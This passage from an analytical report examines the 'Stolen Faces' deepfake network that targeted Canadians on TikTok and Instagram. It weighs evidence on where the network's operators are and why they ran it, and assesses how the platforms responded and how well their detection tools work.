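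Even if only a few Stolen Faces accounts have Chinese registrations, the others could still belong to people in China. Those few may have Chinese registrations because their operators used Chinese SIM cards. But people can take a phone and its SIM card to another country, so the registration wouldn't prove where the operator is now.

Instagram doesn't publish an error rate on these help pages. The evidence is better for X, which began showing accounts' inferred locations in November 2025. VPNs and recent travel made some of its labels wrong, according to Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature*.

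Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X*, studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that claimed to be in the United States. X placed half of them elsewhere. After the location labels appeared, those accounts posted 13.1% less than expected, based on the change in accounts that X placed in the United States. The reduction was 24.4% for accounts placed in Asia and 29.2% for those placed in Africa, but accounts placed in Europe showed no clear change.

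Many of the Asian labels were probably right, because the accounts' owners posted less and would have had little reason to if most of the labels had been mistakes. The European group may include more Americans who had actually moved. Instagram uses its own method, so Raven's label could be more or less reliable than X's.

### Other explanations for the signs

A lull during the Asian night fits better with people posting while they were awake than with scheduled posting. An operator could schedule videos for any hour, but one targeting a Canadian audience would have little reason to pause in the Canadian afternoon and carry on while Canadians slept.

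Registrations are harder to schedule than posts because platforms often send a code that someone has to enter. But people may register many accounts in one sitting. If the operators registered all 293 accounts in ten sittings at random times, there would be a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) that no sitting fell within a given six-hour stretch of the day. The registration times are much stronger evidence if the accounts were opened on many different days.

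Bought accounts may show when and in which country the seller registered them, and perhaps the seller's language settings. Salva Store, the seller of some of Spamouflage's Facebook accounts, also advertised Instagram accounts, according to Fulde-Hardy.

The posting times of a bought account would still reflect the buyer's routine. If posting and registration pause at the same hours, either the operators opened the accounts themselves or the seller lives in a similar time zone. Instagram also shows how many times an account has changed its username, which could reveal that some accounts were bought. Chuai and colleagues found that accounts whose claimed and inferred locations conflicted were more likely to have changed their usernames.

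A VPN could make an operator in Vietnam appear to be in China, but it wouldn't change when the operator slept. China would also be an odd choice, because a US or Canadian location would be far more convincing for narrators who claim to be American or Canadian.

Chinese-language settings have more innocent explanations than the other location clues. Many people in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia use Chinese, as do more than a million people in Canada. Someone who doesn't read Chinese might also have bought a batch of used phones from China and left the settings unchanged. Knowing which script the accounts use would help, because mainland China and Singapore use simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones.

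Operators could also plant false signs. Switching an app to Chinese takes seconds. Faking a daily lull in posting takes more planning, because operators would have to hold back posts at the same hours across more than a hundred accounts, though scheduling software could do this. The language setting, which points specifically to China, is therefore easier to fake than the lull, which is evidence against North America. There is no public evidence that anyone faked either.

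### Location and government involvement

The Chinese settings and registrations are worth following up, but they don't confirm that the operators are in China, and they are even weaker evidence that the Chinese government is involved. For the Threads network it investigated, NewsGuard had evidence of posting during office hours as well as the locations displayed on accounts, but it still couldn't definitively link the network to the Chinese government.

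A private contractor's staff may keep the same hours as civil servants, so a lunch break in the posting times can't show which of them is posting. *Tall Tales* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes hackers who targeted email accounts and whose activity matched the Chinese government's interests. The hackers' narrow focus on breaking into accounts "may indicate" that they were working under contract in a system that uses civilian companies.

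Investigators can know where a company is without knowing who its clients are. Graphika's *Glass Onion* linked 43 web domains to 30 companies and three individuals, all based in China. In some cases, Graphika found contracts between local government bodies and Chinese public relations firms, but in others it found nothing linking the articles to any government or company.

The client and the operators may be in different countries. A company in Manila or Shenzhen could make videos for a customer in Calgary, and the posting times would look the same as if the customer were local. Steel and colleagues judge that the network is run from outside North America, but the client could still be North American.

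Platforms can sometimes identify the people involved. In Canadian parliamentary testimony published on openparliament.ca, Meta said it had connected separate clusters of Spamouflage accounts and attributed the operation to "individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement".

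## Comparison with other fake networks and the question of purpose

Steel and colleagues write that they do not know what the network is for. According to Mon Carnet's summary, they consider three possibilities: political influence, building audiences on accounts for later use or sale, and testing automated production. The researchers found no adverts, sponsors or commercial links to suggest immediate profit, a more familiar motive.

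These explanations can overlap. Someone could test a production system in August, build audiences with it in October and sell the accounts to a political client in December. But the accounts should behave differently under each explanation, and the purposes of several similar networks are better understood.

### Networks that sell advertising

The 340 Facebook pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied existed to make money. Their operators, mostly in Vietnam, used them to send readers to websites that ran fabricated news alongside automated advertising. Canadian companies and public bodies unwittingly paid for some of those ads. The pages have published 355,296 posts since 2025, about celebrities and sport as well as politics, and had a median of 11,000 followers.

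The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Inside the Business of Monetizing American Hate From Cambodia* (2026) describes a similar business, in which at least 500 Facebook pages pose as small American newsrooms and lead readers to 39 websites that earn money from Google AdSense adverts. The pages attract readers with posts that portray Muslims and immigrants as threats, mixed with celebrity gossip and death hoaxes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Hate for profit* (2026) describes a network in Sri Lanka that makes money from anti-migrant content aimed at the UK.

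The Stolen Faces accounts don't send viewers anywhere, so they can't earn money in this way. They also seem to stick more closely to politics than the two larger Facebook networks, which both added gossip. An operator who wanted only clicks would probably have done the same.

However, the narrow focus may partly reflect how the researchers searched, since matching titles and captions could easily miss accounts that the same operators ran about other subjects. In their study of YouTube channels promoting Alberta's secession, Ross and colleagues found channels with the same template that covered US politics, Iran and other topics, but left them out because the study was about Alberta. The figure of 84% Canadian content for the Stolen Faces network covers only the accounts that the researchers found, so the operators' whole output could be less Canadian.

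### When political videos are a business

The 20 YouTube channels looked much more like a political campaign than the Stolen Faces accounts do. Ross and colleagues classified the narration in one-minute segments. In videos that mentioned Alberta, 65% of segments portrayed the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40% on authentic secessionist channels. About 7% favoured joining the United States, compared with 0.6% on the authentic channels.

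Ross and colleagues concluded that political influence was "a plausible objective", though they couldn't confirm the channels' intent. Ross also said in The Tyee's *Dishonest Online Campaign Support Alberta Separatism* (2026) that the purpose might be "clickbait and engagement farming for profit". Bridgman, another of the researchers, said in The Star's *AI 'slopaganda' polluting Canada separatism conversation* (2026) that such topics were lucrative for video makers.

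Reporters at CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, then traced at least three of the channels to the Netherlands. They concluded that the owners wanted money and weren't working for a government, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026). The owners, who may have made thousands of dollars a month, were part of a growing trade in "faceless" YouTube channels, which people run using AI and freelance performers instead of appearing themselves.

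DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026) reports that the investigators linked three Dutch nationals to the videos and to an online course about running such channels. One admitted involvement to the Dutch broadcaster BNR, and the other two denied it. The operator who admitted involvement also told BNR that the channels copied each other but didn't work together, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Dutch Broadcaster Confirms Identity of Someone Running an Alberta Separatist YouTube Channel*. The operator said they would have changed the content if anyone had pointed out the problem earlier. That claim is self-serving, since they had already been caught, but a committed separatist would have been less willing to change the content.

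DutchNews.nl attributes all the videos to the trio, which is more than the evidence in the interview with CBC's reporter supports. If CBC linked only three or four of the 20 channels to the Netherlands, the rest could have different owners and motives.

Even so, the case shows that a network can have a strong political slant and a purely commercial motive. Yotam Ophir, a communications professor quoted by Buffalo Toronto Public Media, gives the older example of teenagers in Macedonia who ran hundreds of pro-Trump accounts in 2016 because pro-Clinton ones drew less engagement. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes a newer American business in which "ghost creators" reach millions of viewers with nearly identical videos attacking Democrats.

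Taking both sides can also be profitable. The Stolen Faces network had roughly as many TikTok followers registered in the United States as in Canada, so an operator who wanted plays had reason to make videos for both audiences.

### Income that outsiders can't see

Even with full transcripts, Ross and colleagues couldn't tell whether the YouTube channels existed for profit. Platforms pay creators privately, and an advert next to a video doesn't show whether the account's owner gets a share of the revenue. The evidence of a profit motive came from reporters who found and questioned the people involved.

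Something similar may happen on Instagram. Resemble AI's *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) describes makers of AI-generated videos who earned money from Meta's payments to creators by posting videos of supposed Britons on Facebook and Instagram. Resemble AI sells deepfake detection and has an interest in publicising such cases, but the method is plausible and requires no sponsor or outside link.

If platforms paid $1 per 1,000 plays, a rate invented for illustration, the Stolen Faces network would have earned about $22,000 from its 22.1 million plays in ninety days, or $7 a video. That could be worthwhile for one person who had automated nearly everything, but it wouldn't pay for a large staff.

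The network's small following makes even this doubtful. Most of its TikTok followers, 30,522 in all, were registered in Canada or the United States, so the total must be below about 61,000, or an average of fewer than 240 for each of the 257 TikTok accounts. TikTok's main payment programme for creators required at least 10,000 followers in 2025. If that rule still applied, at most six of the accounts could have qualified, unless the researchers counted each person only once, however many of the accounts they followed.

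Other kinds of income would be just as hard to see. An operator could sell accounts or charge a client for producing and posting the videos, and neither would require advertising on the accounts.

A lack of visible income is weaker evidence against a commercial motive if commercial networks often hide their income. Nobody has measured what share of commercial or political networks on these platforms show no visible income, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose a researcher thought a commercial motive three times as likely as a political one before looking for adverts. If 20% of commercial networks and 90% of political ones showed no visible income, finding none would lower the chance of a commercial motive from 75% to 40%. If 50% of commercial networks showed none, the chance would fall only to about 63%.

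### Audiences for later use or sale

Someone building audiences to sell would try to turn viewers into followers, because a buyer can reach followers again but gains little from past views by people who didn't follow the account.

By this measure the network did badly. Its TikTok videos gained only one follower for every 300 to 600 plays. Its accounts averaged fewer than 240 followers, far below the median of 11,000 for the pages that Lavigne and colleagues studied and the average of about 5,600 in the Cambodia-linked network, whose pages have a combined 2.8 million followers.

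The comparison is a little unfair because the Stolen Faces accounts were new, and many had probably been posting for only a few weeks. But 242 of the 500 Cambodia-linked pages also date from 2026, so follower counts like theirs don't necessarily take years to build.

Continually adding accounts doesn't fit this explanation very well either. An operator who wanted a large audience could have put more effort into the accounts that were already popular. The network instead spread its videos over 293 accounts, each of which started with no audience.

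Selling the accounts themselves is more plausible, since a buyer may want an account with some history and not care who follows it. Ross and colleagues note that platforms often judge an account's trustworthiness by its age, so buying and rebranding an old account can be better than starting a new one. They saw YouTube channels delete their videos and switch to unrelated subjects such as true crime. Some of the channels had content from before they covered Alberta politics, going back as far as 18 years.

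A seller of aged accounts would have little reason to post divisive politics, though, because videos about cooking or pets would age an account just as well, with less risk of removal. A buyer planning a political campaign might pay more for an account with politically interested followers, but this network's accounts had so few followers that the extra value would be small.

The obvious test would be to watch whether the accounts later change their names or subjects. That is no longer possible for the accounts that, according to CTV News, TikTok removed in November.

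### Trying out automated production

An operator testing a production system would probably start small, vary one thing at a time, and then make more of whatever worked.

Some of the network's behaviour is consistent with an experiment. The network grew by adding accounts, while the average posting rate per active account stayed about the same, as it might if somebody had settled on a procedure for running one account and then repeated it. The six Andrei Jikh reels also resemble an experiment, because they use the same clip with six different scripts. The 161 versions of the ultimatum story do too, if the operators were comparing narrators.

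But an ordinary business would also start small and repeat its successes. The order of the videos would be more informative. If the operators posted one script with several faces on the same day, then used the most-played face in most of the next week's videos, that would look like deliberate testing. If they ignored earlier results when choosing faces, it would look more like they were working through a folder of stolen clips.

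The network used both fully generated avatars and lip-sync deepfakes of real creators. TikTok labelled nearly all of the avatars as AI-made but very few of the deepfakes. An operator testing how to avoid the label should have noticed this and moved away from avatars, so the avatars' share of new videos should have fallen over the ninety days. The researchers could also check this with the data they already have.

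Testing doesn't explain why so many of the videos were about Canada. The trade war may simply have been a convenient subject because it supplied plenty of news to feed into an automated system and interested viewers in two countries. Even if the videos were a test, the purpose of the test would still be unknown.

### Persuading Canadians or dividing them

*Political influence* covers at least two aims, persuading people and dividing them. An operator who wanted to persuade would repeat a consistent message, while one who wanted to divide might give each side something to be angry about.

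Graphika's May 2025 report *Tariff Tirade* describes 1,070 accounts on X that consistently criticised American tariffs and praised countries that resisted them. Between 15 and 18 April 2025, 96.7% of the accounts used at least one of the same eight hashtags. One group focused on Canada, supporting Canadian resistance and sharing news of protests in Vancouver and Ottawa with the hashtag #HandsOffCanadian.

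The reel in which Jikh appears to say that Canada is building a future beyond the United States would have suited that campaign, but the one about Canada's collapsing economy would not have. The Stolen Faces network also switches its narrators' nationality and takes both sides of the trade dispute, so its operators probably did not want to win Canadians over to a single position.

The X accounts also posted about subjects that mattered to China but had nothing to do with tariffs, such as US forces in Japan and visa-free travel to China. Researchers could search the Stolen Faces scripts for similar material. A few hundred videos promoting some other country's interests would be much better evidence of a political client than thousands about a trade war already in the news.

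Whether the network aimed to divide people is harder to test, because almost any mixture of messages would fit that aim. Steel and colleagues write that the videos set Canadians against the United States, their own government and each other. That is a reasonable description of the content, but it doesn't show that division was the aim. Angry videos attract viewers, so an operator who cared only about plays could have made the same ones.

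State-linked networks sometimes spread divisive material. Graphika's *The #Americans* describes three sets of accounts, linked to China's Spamouflage operation, that posed as US voters before the 2026 midterms. So a network's contradictory messages don't rule out state involvement, though they make it less likely that the network is promoting one particular policy.

Persistent posting would be better evidence of a political aim if the posts had no audience. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’* describes a campaign that began in August 2024 and produced 100 to 200 posts a day. Nearly all of its posts on X had at most one like, share or comment, and no more than 30 views. An operator who needed clicks to make money would not keep that up for long. The Stolen Faces network reached a similar daily output, but its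 videos averaged about 6,900 plays, so its operators may have kept going because people were watching.

Political operators also want viewers. Looking at the network's least popular subjects could help separate the motives. Someone who only wanted views should have dropped those subjects, while someone with a political message might have continued with them anyway.

The timing is also some evidence against the idea that the network mainly aimed to influence the votes. If it had, its output should have peaked before the Alberta referendum or one of the elections, but it was still making about 100 videos a day on 4 November, after all four votes. This doesn't count against an attempt to influence opinion about tariffs, because the trade dispute was continuing.

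The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) separately looked for foreign campaigns about Alberta's secession and found no evidence of a covert one by the United States or Russia. This makes those two governments somewhat less likely clients for the network's Alberta videos. It has little bearing on the trade war videos, which people watched much more.

The evidence fits an operator who wanted plays and used whichever stories got them. That makes a commercial aim, perhaps at an early stage, slightly more likely than a political one. But nobody has found any income, and a client who wanted to stir up anger could have paid for the same videos.

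### How investigators identified other operators

Investigators learned much more about who ran some of the other networks because those operators left different kinds of evidence. Facebook disclosed administrators' locations for 119 of the Cambodia-linked pages, and 56 had at least one administrator in Cambodia. Eight of the website registrations also named a location, and all eight gave the Cambodian province of Siem Reap. The operators needed those websites to make money. The Stolen Faces network has no visible business and no websites to register, so investigators lack that useful source of clues.

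The YouTube investigation relied on people involved in the videos. One presenter, a voice actor from Calgary, told CBC that he had been hired by someone in the Netherlands, and he shared the contacts and scripts. Stealing a creator's face avoids the risk that a hired presenter will reveal who is behind the videos. Ashley Hetherington can confirm that she never said the words in Raven's reel, but she has no contract or messages that could lead to the person who made it.

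Global Affairs Canada had high confidence that China was responsible for the Spamouflage campaign. Its analysts found accounts that had taken part in earlier Spamouflage campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections. They also recognised the operation's usual methods and mistakes, such as Chinese characters left in posts by accident. Meta had already attributed Spamouflage, so the analysts could identify the operator by linking the new campaign to that operation.

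The choice of victim supported this conclusion. The deepfakes showed a Chinese-speaking commentator in Canada who had criticised the Chinese government, and made him appear to accuse Canadian politicians of corruption and affairs. Discrediting him was one of the campaign's aims. By contrast, nothing suggests that the Stolen Faces operators had anything against Hetherington or Jikh. They seem to have wanted a convincing person talking to a camera, so their choice of faces reveals little about who they are.

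Graphika had less evidence for its X network and drew a weaker conclusion. It couldn't attribute the accounts to any known operation, but it judged the operators "very likely" (a probability of 80% to 95% on its scale) to be aligned with China's interests. It based this judgement on the accounts' consistent message and their resemblance to earlier Chinese operations. The Stolen Faces videos have no such consistent message.

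### Earlier thefts of creators' likenesses

People were stealing creators' likenesses for political and commercial videos well before August 2026. The campaign against the Chinese-speaking commentator goes back to at least 2023, when Spamouflage accounts sent deepfakes of him to members of the Canadian Parliament. The later campaign also posted videos on TikTok and YouTube, and used look-alike accounts with his picture and a username similar to his.

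In 2024, news organisations reported that someone had used the face of Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian YouTuber, in Chinese-language videos. The AI version of her posed as a Russian woman who admired China and sold Russian goods. Her case resembles this one because the face belonged to an ordinary creator and the operators mixed political messages with product sales. The same year, reporters found that accounts on X supporting Donald Trump had used photos of European fashion influencers and presented them as American voters. Those accounts used only still pictures and written posts.

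Some of the YouTube channels about Alberta used real performers, not all of whom had agreed to it. The Calgary actor spoke the words himself, but he had recorded the script about separatism as an audition. He heard nothing more, and the recording then appeared on YouTube.

Advertisers also steal likenesses. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman found fabricated images of herself promoting a weight-loss drug, a cosmetics brand and a blood test. The motive is much easier to infer in such cases because the advert has to name the product.

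### What was new

Steel and colleagues write that the network stands out for its theft of likenesses, political focus, reach and growth, and lack of any visible way to make money. Most of these features have separate precedents. AI-made political videos aimed at Canadians had already reached millions of people by July 2025, according to DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada* (2025). Reusing one script with many faces also has a precedent. ISPR describes at least 40 Chinese-language clips about Singapore in which different AI-generated narrators delivered identical anti-government scripts.

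The network's reach is impressive but hard to compare with that of the 20 YouTube channels. It drew 22.1 million plays in ninety days, while the channels took about a year to get nearly 40 million views. But the YouTube videos averaged about 16 minutes and a TikTok play may last a second, so people could easily have spent more total time watching the YouTube channels.

The Stolen Faces operators used creators in a more unusual way, as interchangeable presenters. They could take a few seconds of somebody talking about dating, attach any script, and give the same face a different opinion in the next video. By contrast, the Spamouflage deepfakes attacked a particular critic, and Loiek's double was a recurring character with a fixed nationality and opinions.

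Lip-syncing existing clips also takes less work than recording a real person for every video. The five YouTube channels with human narrators needed someone to record each script, which probably limited how quickly they could react to the news. Once the Stolen Faces operators had a suitable clip, they needed only a new voice track and another run of the lip-sync software. None of the other networks described here used this method to make political videos for a Canadian audience on such a scale.

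## What creators, viewers and platforms reported

### The creators

Canadian political commentator Cole Bennett, who has hundreds of thousands of followers, learned from them about the deepfakes of himself. In October, while he was posting about the Alberta referendum, some followers "started sending me videos", he told Serapio.

Unlike the footage, testimony like this can establish that a creator did not consent. Serapio describes the videos of Bennett as content he never created or endorsed. The summary by Steel and colleagues doesn't quote Ashley Hetherington or Andrei Jikh, so their lack of consent is an inference. The inference is safe because an American who posts about dating is very unlikely to have agreed to discuss Alberta's referendum on an account called Raven.

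Nobody has publicly shown that Bennett's deepfakes came from this network, but it should be easy to check. His followers' messages probably contain links or account names, which the researchers could compare with their list of 293 accounts. They could also search the 3,201 videos for his face. Serapio calls the October incidents "the latest", which implies there were earlier ones. If any of those predate 7 August, either someone else made them or the network is older than its first known videos.

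It is also unclear how the videos of Bennett were made. He said the words coming out of his mouth weren't his, which suggests a lip-sync deepfake. But he also described "an AI voice over my video", which could mean someone replaced only the sound. Comparing his mouth movements in these videos with those in the original footage would settle this.

Advertisers stole the likeness of the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman and made her appear to promote a weight-loss drug. Followers filled her inbox with questions about the drug because the endorsement seemed out of character, according to SmarterArticles.

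This kind of warning depends on a creator's followers coming across the fake, which is less likely when the operators aim it at a different audience. Suppose 6,900 people watch a video, and each viewer who follows the creator has a 1% chance of alerting them. If 1% of viewers follow the creator, as might be true for a Canadian political commentator, there is a 50% chance that at least one gets in touch. If only 0.1% do, as might be true for an American who talks about dating, the chance is about 7%. The creators who speak to reporters may therefore be unrepresentative, since others may not know that anyone has used their face.

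Schuman and her manager reported the drug advert to Meta, but it took weeks of pressure to get it taken down. A fake advert for a cosmetics brand was still circulating when the Guardian covered the case in September.

Those were paid adverts, and Meta may handle ordinary posts differently. Even so, reporting videos one by one would be a poor defence against this network. If Jikh had persuaded Instagram to remove one of the six reels made from his clip, the other five would still have been online, and the operators could have reused the clip on another account.

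### What the comments show

Only 6.3% of the comments that the researchers analysed raised the possibility of a fake, a bot or propaganda, according to Mon Carnet's summary. This figure does not measure how many commenters or viewers believed the videos.

Most people who watch a video don't comment, and those who spot a fake may be especially likely to scroll past. Suppose 10,000 people watch a video and 4,000 realise it is fake. If one in 1,000 of those 4,000 comments that it is fake, and one in 100 of the other 6,000 comments on tariffs or Trump, the video will get four comments from the first group and 60 from the second. Only about 6% of the comments would then express suspicion, even though 40% of the viewers had noticed the fake.

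The figure could also overstate how many people noticed the altered faces. Someone who calls a video propaganda may still think the person on screen said the words, and "bot" may be an insult aimed at another commenter. Separate figures for comments about the face or voice, the account, and the message would be more useful.

Comments on genuine videos would provide a baseline for the 6.3% figure. People often accuse their political opponents of being bots, so 5% of the comments under real Canadian videos about tariffs might contain similar accusations. In that case, 6.3% would be little evidence that viewers had noticed anything unusual. If the baseline were 0.5%, many of the suspicious comments would probably be reactions to signs that the videos were fake.

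The result also depends on which comments the researchers collected. TikTok and Instagram let account owners delete comments and filter out chosen words, so an operator could hide any comment containing "AI" or "fake". If the researchers took only the top comments on each video, the platforms' ranking would also affect the result.

Some comments may not come from real viewers. In a test, NATO StratCom COE, a NATO-accredited research centre that studies propaganda and online manipulation, bought fake comments on advertising posts. After 72 hours, the Instagram posts had received 340% of the expected number. Sellers delivered about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube and none on TikTok.

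The TikTok result is somewhat reassuring because most of the network's accounts are on TikTok, but the centre tested comments on adverts, and the network's videos were ordinary posts. There is no public evidence that the network's operators bought comments. If they did, the fake commenters would presumably have praised the videos or argued about tariffs, which would have lowered the share of comments that voiced suspicion.

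Even a small share of comments expressing doubt could warn many viewers. If 6.3% of comments did so and were scattered at random, someone who read ten would have a 48% chance of seeing at least one that did. The real chance could be much lower if these comments were concentrated under a few videos or appeared far down the page.

An experiment would be a better way to find out how many people the videos fooled. Researchers could show people a mixture of altered and genuine videos and ask whether each one is fake. The genuine videos are essential because someone who distrusts everything would correctly identify every fake. If participants called 70% of the altered videos fake, but also 50% of the genuine ones, they would be suspicious but not very good at telling the difference.

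The instructions would also matter, because people who know they are taking part in a deepfake test will watch the mouth more closely than people scrolling through TikTok. One solution would be to show the videos in an imitation feed, ask viewers about the videos' subject first, and then ask whether anything seemed wrong with the speaker.

### Who the videos reached

Slightly more of the network's TikTok followers were registered in Canada than in the United States, although the United States has about eight times Canada's population. The network therefore had roughly nine times as many followers per person in Canada as in the United States, which fits the researchers' conclusion that it targeted Canadians.

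Canadians may have made up a smaller share of the viewers than of the followers, because a Canadian who sees a video about Carney has more reason to follow the account than an American does. If each play were twice as likely to gain a follower in Canada as in the United States, Canadians would account for only 36% of the plays in the two countries, despite making up 53% of the followers.

Followers can't have produced most of the plays unless they watched the videos repeatedly. The accounts had fewer than 61,000 TikTok followers in total and posted an average of about 11 videos each. If every follower had watched every video from the account they followed once, that would make about 670,000 plays, less than 4% of the roughly 18 million on TikTok. The share would be higher if the most-followed accounts posted more than average, but even if they posted three times as many videos, it would be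 only about 11%.

TikTok's recommendations probably account for most of the rest. Bennett made the same point about people researching the referendum, telling Serapio that "these are the videos that are going up in their algorithm". Some people may have found the videos by searching or received them from friends. TikTok has data on how viewers reached each video, so it could work out how much each route contributed.

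Operators can also buy views. PPC Land's *cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* describes a 2025 experiment in which the NATO centre paid about €252 for over 100,000 units of fake engagement from more than 30,000 accounts. Four weeks later, most of it was still up on most platforms.

That is about a quarter of a cent per unit. At the same price, 22.1 million plays would cost about €56,000, although prices differ between likes, comments and views. A client with a political aim could afford this, but it would be a strange expense for someone hoping to make money from the plays. There is no public evidence that the network bought plays.

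If 10 million Canadians each played 100 TikTok videos a day for ninety days, they would have played 90 billion videos. Even if all 18 million of the network's TikTok plays were genuine and half were in Canada, the network would account for only one in every 10,000 of those videos.

A small group of people could have been affected much more than this average indicates. People who watch many videos about tariffs will probably be shown more of them, so some may have seen the network's videos every day. The 5.1 million plays of the ultimatum story could have come from 5.1 million people watching once, or from 500,000 people watching about ten times each.

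None of these figures measures persuasion. A person may watch a video without believing it, or share it to mock it. Some people who believed the ultimatum story may have held the same opinions of Trump and Carney before seeing it. To measure the effect, researchers could show the story to a randomly chosen group, show another group an unrelated video, and ask both about Trump and Carney a week later. Afterward, they would have to tell the participants the story was false.

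### How the platforms responded

TikTok was working on related problems before the network's first videos appeared. On 14 July, Southern reported that TikTok planned to test detection of AI spam accounts, covering financial advice and medical content as well as politics. TikTok had also joined the steering committee of C2PA, the group behind Content Credentials. Noovo Info's *Contenus générés par l’IA* (2026) reports that TikTok said in July it was tackling accounts that offered only AI-generated videos.

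Such a policy should clearly apply to an account that posts nothing but lip-sync deepfakes, but TikTok's label caught only 4% of the network's videos built on real footage. At that rate, if each video had the same independent chance of being caught, an account with 11 of these videos would have a 36% chance of getting at least one label. If TikTok looks for spam accounts by counting the videos it has recognised as AI, most such accounts would seem to be posting genuine footage.

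This could help explain how the network kept growing, but TikTok may not have been running the test in Canada and may use other signals, such as repeated captions. All 293 accounts were still active on 11 November.

The researchers published their study the next day. By late morning on 13 November, TikTok had said it had removed accounts associated with the network, according to CTV News. The timing strongly suggests that the study or reporters' questions about it prompted the removals, though TikTok could have been investigating already.

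The phrase "accounts associated with" the network could refer to all 257 TikTok accounts or only some of them. It is unclear whether Meta removed the 36 Instagram accounts, which had drawn about 4 million plays and include Raven and the account with the Jikh reels.

TikTok acted much faster here than Meta did on Schuman's complaint. The comparison is rough because the companies and the kinds of content differ. But the researchers had a big advantage over any single creator, because they could give the platforms a list of related accounts and the evidence connecting them.

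The videos came down late, probably after most of the viewing had already happened. Removing them doesn't correct what people saw, and viewers who return to a deleted video won't learn that the speaker was fake unless TikTok tells them.

Removing the accounts may not stop the operators for long. If they started again with three accounts on 13 November and grew as fast as before, they would be back to 157 active accounts by about 11 February 2027. They could grow faster this time because they already have the clips and know how to alter them. Blocking the operators' devices and phone numbers would slow them down more than deleting accounts one at a time.

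### TikTok's likeness tool

On 20 November, a week after the removals, TikTok announced the global launch of a tool that helps people find AI-generated videos of themselves. It had begun testing the tool with creators by mid-July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026). The test was for American creators who agreed to take part, according to *TikTok проти дейпфейків* (Кратюк).

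Reports differ on who can use TikTok's detection tool. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, mentions politicians and government officials. The AFP report published by CP24 says the tool is also for accounts with many followers, and that TikTok is introducing it gradually. If AFP is right, Bennett would probably qualify eventually, but a creator with a few thousand followers might not.

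Users first prove their identity through an outside verification service. Kitson explains that TikTok then alerts them to suspicious videos or accounts that use their likeness, which they can report to its safety staff for investigation. Chen (2026), in *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections*, adds that the tool is opt-in and that users can review each flagged item before reporting it.

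The review is useful because creators know at once whether they agreed to a video, such as an AI translation of their own work, and software can't detect that consent.

How well the tool would have worked on this network depends on how TikTok searches for videos. Software that matches faces should find a lip-sync deepfake fairly easily, but the tool is meant to find AI-generated content. If TikTok compares faces only in videos it has already recognised as AI, the tool would miss nearly every AI video that TikTok fails to label.

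For example, suppose the operators made 100 deepfakes of one creator. If TikTok compared faces only in videos it had already recognised as AI-generated, and it recognised 4% of them, the creator would get at most four alerts. If it compared faces in all videos and found 90% of the matches, the creator would get 90, but might have to look through 1,000 ordinary reposts and reaction videos to find them. According to Chen, TikTok has published no accuracy figures for the tool, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

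The tool wouldn't have found the reels of Hetherington or Jikh that Steel and colleagues describe, because those were on Instagram. It might have found other videos of them if the network also used their faces on TikTok. Hetherington is American, so she could have been eligible for the July test, but she would have had to join it before anyone knew about the network. Bennett is Canadian, so he would have had to wait for the global launch, which came a month after his followers wrote to him.

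YouTube has a similar tool, according to CP24. Кратюк writes that TikTok, unlike Meta, will check only creators who consent. Requiring consent protects people who don't want a platform to analyse their face, but it leaves out creators who haven't heard of the tool or don't expect anyone to impersonate them. Hetherington, for example, had little reason to expect that someone would turn a video about dating into commentary on Canadian tariffs.

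The operators could also adapt by choosing creators with fewer followers. They don't seem to need famous faces, since most viewers probably don't recognise the speaker. These smaller creators would be less likely to qualify for the tool and would have fewer followers to notice and report the impersonation.

### The public AI checker

TikTok launched a second tool at the same time, called Identify AI-Generated Content, which people can use without a TikTok account. According to Kitson, users can upload video or audio files of up to 100 MB and images of up to 20 MB. The tool looks for invisible watermarks and data that apps owned by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, add to the files they produce. These apps include the video editor CapCut and the AI image and video generator Dreamina. TikTok says it deletes the file after the check and doesn't use it to train AI.

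The checker can't identify a deepfake from the appearance of the face. If the network's operators used another company's lip-sync software, the checker would find nothing, even if the mouth movements were obviously unnatural. Nobody has published which software the operators used.

A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a video is genuine, and there is a risk that people will take "no AI found" to mean that it is real. Suppose ByteDance's apps produced 20% of lip-sync deepfakes and the checker recognised 90% of those. It would catch only 18% of all lip-sync deepfakes. Someone who thought a video had a 50% chance of being fake should lower that estimate only to 45% after a negative result, even if the checker never flagged a genuine video.

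A positive result would be more useful, but it might not show what the AI had changed. The creator might have used an AI tool to replace the background, for example. The viewer would still need to find the original video or ask the creator whether they had said those words.

Both tools also require users to enrol or upload a file, and people who use the checker must already suspect that something is wrong. Most viewers who come across a 200-second reel about tariffs won't download it to run a test. A warning on the video itself would reach far more of them, so the failure of TikTok's automatic label matters more than the checker's limits.

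### Canadian law

Serapio lists the Strong and Free Elections Act and the Safe Social Media Act among the federal government's steps against deepfakes and disinformation. The first received royal assent in June 2026, before the network's first known videos. The second was still a bill in committee in mid-November, so it could not yet require TikTok or Meta to act on the videos. Federal election law is also poorly suited to this network, because three of the four votes during its first ninety days were provincial and the fourth was American. Even a strict ban on impersonation would be hard to enforce against unidentified people who are almost certainly outside North America. Mohit Rajhans, a technology commentator, told Serapio that governments and social media companies need to share much more information to find those responsible. In this case, the most useful information would be the platforms'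 sign-up and login records.
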